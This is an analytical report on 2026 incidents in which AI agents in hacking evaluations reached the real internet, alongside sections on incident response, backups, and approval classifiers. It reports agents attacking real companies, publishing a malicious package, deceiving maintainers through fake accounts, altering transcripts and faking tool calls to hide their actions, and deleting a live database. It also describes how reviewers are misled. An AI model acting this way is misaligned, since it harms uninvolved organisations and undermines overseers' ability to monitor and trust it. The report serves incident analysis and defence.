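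Anthropic reported first, on 30 July. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, it had searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew until the review.

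OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case on 4 August. One of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed its own case the next day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta did not name the model, but Mann identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

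Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name, and their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. In most runs the model stayed within those addresses, but in a handful it targeted the real domain, which lacked several common protections.

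The open network connection explains the incidents as a group better than the matching name does. The name accounts for the website attacks, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and it reported a matching name in only one of them. With the network closed, that match would have been a harmless coincidence.

Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure measures how often a model attacks a real system when it can, because most of Anthropic's test environments have no internet connection and Irregular doesn't say how many of its simulations had one.

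### What Claude did in Anthropic's three cases

The four runs involving the matching name used Claude Opus 4.7. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found that it could reach a real one, and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three cases.

Mythos 5, a newer model, found instructions in its simulated network for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model created a malicious package and published it there under that name so that the fictional company's systems would install it. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, and the model tried several ways to pay for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't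 require one.

The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Like the processing workers at Hugging Face, the scanner opened strangers' files on a system with access to valuable credentials. It apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, so the code could send out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

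In the remaining case, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets online. It broke into one company's application using well-known techniques.

None of the intrusions required a new vulnerability. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

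### Recognising a real target

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued each time. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, and it never reconsidered. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date as evidence that someone had staged the environment. The internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.

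Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the cases were not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern because each model faced a different scenario with different clues, and two of the three models appear in only one run each. The research model also stopped only after it had compromised a real company.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That is reasonable for the open connection, which no model caused, but less convincing for Opus 4.7's actions. Anthropic says that when a model knew a system was real and kept going, the model assumed the system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Even in those two, a human tester in the model's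 place would be expected to stop and ask after finding a real company's customer data.

Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope, but a test in Britain the same month gives some reason to doubt that.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, using seven models across 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

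In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious actions came from an agent running Mythos 5. It found an open-source project that it seems to have mistakenly connected with its task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and created a second account to vouch for the change. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to delay the second account's support by a few minutes so that it would look independent. A maintainer refused the change.

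AISI found no real-world harm, though the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing its code. AISI is unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. It also concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also put attack material meant for the simulated network on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. OpenAI says the setup did not work and that there is no evidence anyone contacted it.

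Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

These percentages do not estimate how often a coding agent will attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to break into something, which a developer who wants a failing test fixed does not do, and had removed a filter that customers' agents normally have. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI says this cannot explain everything, because some agents went too far even with the instructions they needed. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the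 challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs are therefore not independent, and repeating the same exercise could give quite a different figure.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. It didn't say what they were allowed to do on the open internet, so this case isn't a clean test of Anthropic's suggestion. But the agents had a fairly clear description of their target and still tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with it.

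Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems, and it says none tried to break out, but the virtual machines did not protect anyone else on the internet. AISI says it already used detailed network limits in all its other evaluations. It says it had accepted the risk in this one with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

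### An Australian Medicare portal

In all of these tests, somebody had asked the agent to hack something. But in June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia although its task was to research medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, local time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then took public and non-public data from the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health system. OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other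 files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

The institute's refusal was an enforced limit, and it held. The portal's server should have refused too, but it had a flaw. OpenAI's agent evidently had enough freedom on the internet to exploit that flaw, and it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. Restricting the agent to reading web pages might not have prevented this, since it got in through an interface for public queries. Working from saved copies of websites would have kept it from reaching the live server, but also from getting any figures that the portal produces only on request.

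OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Services Australia staff first saw the email the following afternoon. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that employees had treated the matter as a technical problem, and he accepted that this was not good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) counts at least four instances of OpenAI's agents accessing Australian government sites by September.

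The official inquiries have so far focused on reporting and outside scrutiny. On 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to review the protections on its own data, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A separate rapid review by government agencies made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) reports that companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits.

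The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations, including incident-reporting deadlines and "employee-like access" to AI companies for evaluators. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of the recommendations changes the law by itself. The government has not published the rapid review's findings, so outsiders can't tell what network limits, if any, OpenAI had placed on the agent. Faster reporting would have helped Services Australia fix its server sooner, but the agent had finished with the portal long before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

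### Checking the network from inside

Irregular's prompt described the environment as everyone believed it to be, but nobody checked whether the description was true. AISI made a related mistake when it gave some agents a prompt that wrongly implied the task had no permitted solution. It also relied on telling the agents to stay within the simulated networks. Both organisations relied on statements where they should have used checks or enforced limits.

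A false statement that the network is closed may be worse than no statement. It gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that a target is real, as Mythos 5 did with the certificates. It may also make staff less watchful, because traffic that would look alarming on an open network looks like part of the exercise.

The remedy is to test the connection from inside the agent's container before each run. Reading the firewall's settings is not enough, because they show only what someone meant to block, and traffic may have another way out. A small program in the container can try to contact an internet server that the testers control. It should try both by name and by numeric address, since blocking name lookups alone leaves direct connections open. It should also try through every proxy or package server the agent can use. If any attempt succeeds, the harness should not start the run.

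The program has to repeat these attempts from the other machines in the simulated network, because the agent's task is to take them over. Anthropic says the misconfiguration left internet access on machines that Claude reached as part of the exercise, so a test run only from the agent's own container could have missed some of that access.

A failed connection proves little if the outside server is down or the test program is broken. The testers therefore also need to run the program from a machine they know is online, where it should succeed. The outside server should keep its own log, in case a request gets out but the reply does not come back.

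Two further checks would address what led models to look elsewhere. Testers can confirm that the simulated target responds and that the task can be solved by the intended route, which AISI now plans to do. They can also look up every invented company name again before each run, as Irregular now proposes, because someone may have registered the name since the previous run.

All of this has to be automatic because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in two or three days. It should still cost little compared with the runs themselves, which can go on for hundreds of steps. Anthropic agrees that carefully validating every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Because the connection was open, such a test would almost certainly have found it.

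This test would not have found the route that OpenAI's agents took through Artifactory, which opened only after they had exploited an unknown flaw. It also cannot determine what an agent should be able to contact when it needs the internet, as AISI's did. The testers first have to write a list of permitted destinations and enforce it outside the agent's control. The same program can then confirm that those destinations respond and that a sample of others does not.

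## Incident records: how agents' actions were detected, stopped and undone

Testing the network before each run can find a connection left open, but not an unknown flaw. If an agent still gets past its limits, the damage depends on how soon people notice, whether they can stop the agent and how much they can restore.

Faster detection would not have helped at PocketOS, because the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. Crane was watching when it happened, and he writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 but needed just over three days to extract the first secrets from Hugging Face, so even a fairly slow response could have prevented the break-in.

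| What the agents did | Time they needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted PocketOS's volume | Nine seconds | Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes |
| Went from internet access to Hugging Face's first secrets | Just over three days | The alert that led to the discovery came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet |
| Went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access in several clusters | Under 13 hours | Hugging Face had cut network access by 13 July, about two and a half days after the first theft |
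| Read 956 secrets inside OpenAI on 19 July | Under three hours after the alert | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

### The warnings before July's intrusion

OpenAI later found that agents had written their first file to Artifactory, its package server, on 20 April. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI does not say what the team did about them.

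On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, but responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July.

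The advice is partly understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic and an alert linked to one is easy to dismiss. But two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, the responders knew that the agents were exchanging messages through a package server, which the test did not call for.

The next warning was Artifactory's outage on 4 July, which led staff to the agents' unauthorised accounts. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the June responders had known. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that the company deleted the agents' messages during the clean-up. OpenAI repaired a compromised server and let the hacking tests resume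 on 7 July, without dealing with the behaviour that had compromised it.

The 27 June alert, the outage and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends, when agents work at the same pace as on weekdays. OpenAI does not say whether the timing slowed its staff.

ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, which summarises the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, reports that none of the agents alerted a human, so staff had to notice the problem themselves. It also says that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering their own transcripts to hide what they had done, and a few found a way to fake tool calls. OpenAI says such attempts were aimed almost entirely at the automatic scorer, and that none it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on keeping the logs where an agent can't edit them.

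### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests by accounts associated with Artifactory, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. Staff began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37, after the agents had read the 956 secrets and taken control of a host machine.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from starting. It initially denied these research workloads any outbound network access, required each to run in a microVM and eventually removed Artifactory from the environment.

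That day staff also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. For most of a week, Hugging Face had known about the attack but could only shut the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could have stopped them but didn't know they were responsible.

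Shutting down the model took longer than shutting down the test. By 23 July staff had reported all workloads using that family of research models shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model), which had been little used. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt runs by task, agent or type of workload, which should make runs harder to overlook.

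### Who may stop a run

OpenAI has since given its responders clearer authority. An automated monitor examines the models' reasoning and tool calls, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging concerning activity. Such monitoring previously focused more on the company's internal use of coding agents than on research runs. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

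The new rule requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue, much like default denial, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If staff had received and handled the alert of 19 July within these limits, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. This assumes that staff would have known what to pause, but on the day they did not link the alert to ExploitGym until later. A response that takes an hour would still be too slow to prevent a nine-second database deletion.

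The rule also means a false alarm can interrupt an expensive experiment if staff can't clear it quickly. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. It claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A common example is a fake key that no legitimate program has reason to use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Fake keys could work well against agents that collect and test as many credentials as these did, and should raise fewer false alarms than a general search for unusual behaviour.

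### Weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security alerts, separating serious ones from the daily noise. The company wrote on 16 July that this system had exposed the intrusion by connecting several signals. According to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals' priority did not rise as it should have and nothing combined them. Both accounts can be true if the triage system connected the signals late. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after staff had cut network access.

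The number of attempts partly explains the delay. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces extracts from the timeline in which Hugging Face writes that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. The agents also sent commands and results through well-known public services, which do not trigger alarms that look for disreputable addresses. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

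To find out what the agents had done, the company retrieved some of their logs from the Modal container they had used as a base. According to Hugging Face's replay of the incident, the company recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. It then matched them with records from its own systems. Language-model agents did much of the reading, and the company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

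This work directly affected the clean-up, because staff can replace stolen keys individually only if they know which ones were stolen. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A company that couldn't do this would have to replace every credential that a compromised machine could have read. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more broadly as a precaution, which was sensible because the recovered logs may have been incomplete.

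### Why hosted models refused to read the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

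The refusals hindered Hugging Face at a bad moment, but attackers can also claim to be doing defensive work. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 told the model that it was testing defences, and a provider that accepted Hugging Face's explanation without checking would have to accept that one too. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, replies in effect that providers should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards.

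Kothari's proposal seems the better one for hosted models, but it works only if the provider checks the customer beforehand. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the urgent analysis of the attack was over. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That requires suitable hardware, but it doesn't depend on a provider's decision during an emergency.

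### How Railway recovered the database

Abdelwahab's post confirms that Railway recovered the PocketOS database and that the customer has all its data back. He does not say explicitly which copy Railway used. It was probably one of Railway's off-site disaster backups, but some ordinary backups may also have survived, because he writes only that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could restore the data.

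Railway may not do the same for other customers. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, from any snapshot or backup the company had. A Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. This is hard to reconcile with Railway's statement that it keeps off-site copies for everyone, unless Railway did not normally use them to correct customers' mistakes. The reply also shows that Railway's staff knew the API and the website handled deletions differently before PocketOS lost its data.

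Railway has since removed that difference and delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab explains in another post that when a request arrives, Railway's software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. The owner can cancel before that time. Railway has also promised a clearer interface for creating tokens, but this would not limit what existing tokens can do.

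A 48-hour delay would have been more than long enough for Crane, who noticed at once. It is less useful if nobody looks at the system over a long weekend, and useless if the agent's token also lets it skip the delay. The provider also has to store data for two more days when customers did want it deleted, which seems a small drawback if hasty deletions can be reversed.

### Snapshots, rollback and separate backups

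If an agent overwrites data instead of deleting it, the owner needs an earlier version. A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Many storage systems take snapshots without copying everything. They keep the old blocks of data and write any changes elsewhere, so a snapshot is quick to take and uses little space until the data changes.

File-system rollback returns a whole folder or disk to such a snapshot. Unlike the copies that Claude Code makes before it edits a file, a rollback can reverse changes made by shell commands and by any program the agent started. A harness could take a snapshot before each task and let the developer return to it if something goes wrong. However, a rollback also removes any good work done since the snapshot, including the developer's own. It can't reverse a change to a remote database, because the database's files are on another machine.

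Snapshots are often stored with the original or under the same account, so an agent with broad access can delete both. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots. Madden gives no details and writes for a company that sells database tools, but PocketOS lost access to its volume and backups in the same way.

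Keeping a second live copy in another region doesn't solve this problem, because the system may repeat the deletion there. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a 2024 incident, not involving an AI agent, in which Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund with $124 billion. Copies in several Google regions did not protect the fund, but a backup with another company did. Dependence on Google also affected Railway's customers in May 2026, when Google blocked Railway's account and took the service offline.

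A separate backup is therefore the more dependable protection, provided that the agent has no credential for it and the owner occasionally tests restoring it. It also has to go back far enough, because a company that keeps only last night's copy can't recover from an error it discovers a week later.

If an intruder has controlled a machine, restoring a recent snapshot can bring back the intruder's accounts and programs. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, and OpenAI began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Even rebuilding isn't enough if a stolen signing key remains valid, and the key stolen from Artifactory was still valid on 19 July.

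### What cannot be undone

Replacing a leaked key can't undo the copying of data while the key still worked. According to SC Media, the stolen files that outsiders collected from the agents' public repositories came from less than nine hours of the operation. Deleting the repositories would not have deleted those copies.

An agent's operator also can't roll back another organisation's systems. OpenAI could stop its tests and restrict access to its model, but only Hugging Face could repair its clusters, and it first had to know what the agents had done to them. The operator can help by preserving its logs and handing them over quickly. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI didn't tell the agency until almost a month after recording the incident internally.

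Recovering lost data also does not undo what happened while it was missing. PocketOS got its bookings back, but only after the rental companies had served Saturday's customers without them.

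## Usage data and a controlled study: do approval prompts work?

An approval prompt can stop a harmful command before it does damage, but only if the person reads the command, sees the danger and refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed public data on how often people do this. Anthropic published the data to explain why it was handing most approvals to an action classifier, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

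### A 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users approve commands without paying attention. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. If one command in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approved 713 of 720 requests in the sample described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026). The comparison with plans doesn't show inattention either, because a user can reject a safe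 plan to get a different design.

The settings data are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell command. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python."

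Some people who bypass the checks may be running the agent in a container with nothing valuable in it, which is reasonable. Without a classifier, the others would often have no check at all.

### One dangerous prompt in each session

Measuring attention requires showing people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

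The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with almost 15% of those it caught.

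Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

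The true rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6%, because the testers had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and may recognise the name of a live server that means nothing to a tester. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would have raised the testers' rate. To match the classifier, the rate for developers would have to be more than six times higher than 13.6%.

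The test was probably also easier for the classifier than real use. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the task, which helps a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic designed the study, and its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The study also counted only dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier blocks harmless work.

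### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier runs after the ordinary permission rules. Anthropic's documentation says rules that forbid a call or require asking the user still apply, whatever the classifier would decide. A narrow rule that allows one command lets it run without classifier review. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as those for interpreters, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.

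Reading files needs no review, and neither do most edits to files inside the project, because the developer can check those later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to the classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so those explanations can't sway the classifier, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the classifier receives the number but not the list. Anthropic has since given it a few more facts, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved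 work.

A fast filter first decides whether to block each action, with instructions to block when in doubt, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower step cut this to 0.4%. But the slower step also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

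In auto mode, some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is blocked this way by default, and an organisation can add other actions. To do any of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The classifier blocks many other destructive actions too, but the user can override those blocks by describing the exact action.

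When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code treats that as a denial. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, it ends the run.

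Those limits matter because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through. If each dangerous attempt had an 11% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, an agent that made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Stopping it after three straight denials would reduce that to about 30%, provided it made no approved calls between attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

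Denials can also block harmless actions, and counting them doesn't show whether they were correct. Anthropic cites the roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, that include a denial as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

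OpenAI's Auto-review handles far fewer actions because it mostly reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as contacting a blocked address or editing files outside the permitted folders. In the sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review refused seven requests; Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

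OpenAI also gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer gets tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. It could, for example, read the list from which an agent chose a job number. But tool outputs can also contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the cases of overstepping, perhaps because the longer record exposed it to more of the agent's own framing. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two designs on the same ambiguous requests, so it isn't clear which is better overall.

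Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's study, though the cases differ. The reviewer also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

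Trębacz and colleagues report that people and models trying to mislead the reviewer sometimes got it to approve commands it should have refused. They also acknowledge that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

### Flagged sessions from real use

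The 1,053 testers worked on invented tasks, so Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

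Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic says it found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The sample is useful because the users were doing their own work, but it can't show how often either mode leads to harm. The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, and that the systems flagged all of them. If the systems also flagged 150 harmless sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 410 with auto mode, seriously harmful sessions would make up about 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode's sessions run longer and give the systems more to flag. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers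 that would rule it out.

The users also chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval because they work on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The result fits the controlled study but adds only modest support.

### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also had two outside organisations attack the classifier. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% is probably higher than the miss rate in ordinary use.

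Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in July 2026, with 72 scenarios that it ran ten times each against every setup.

| Setup | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

These results are better evidence about the Claude models than about the classifier. With the checks bypassed, only about one attack in a thousand succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. In Codex, attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, however, so some of the difference may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

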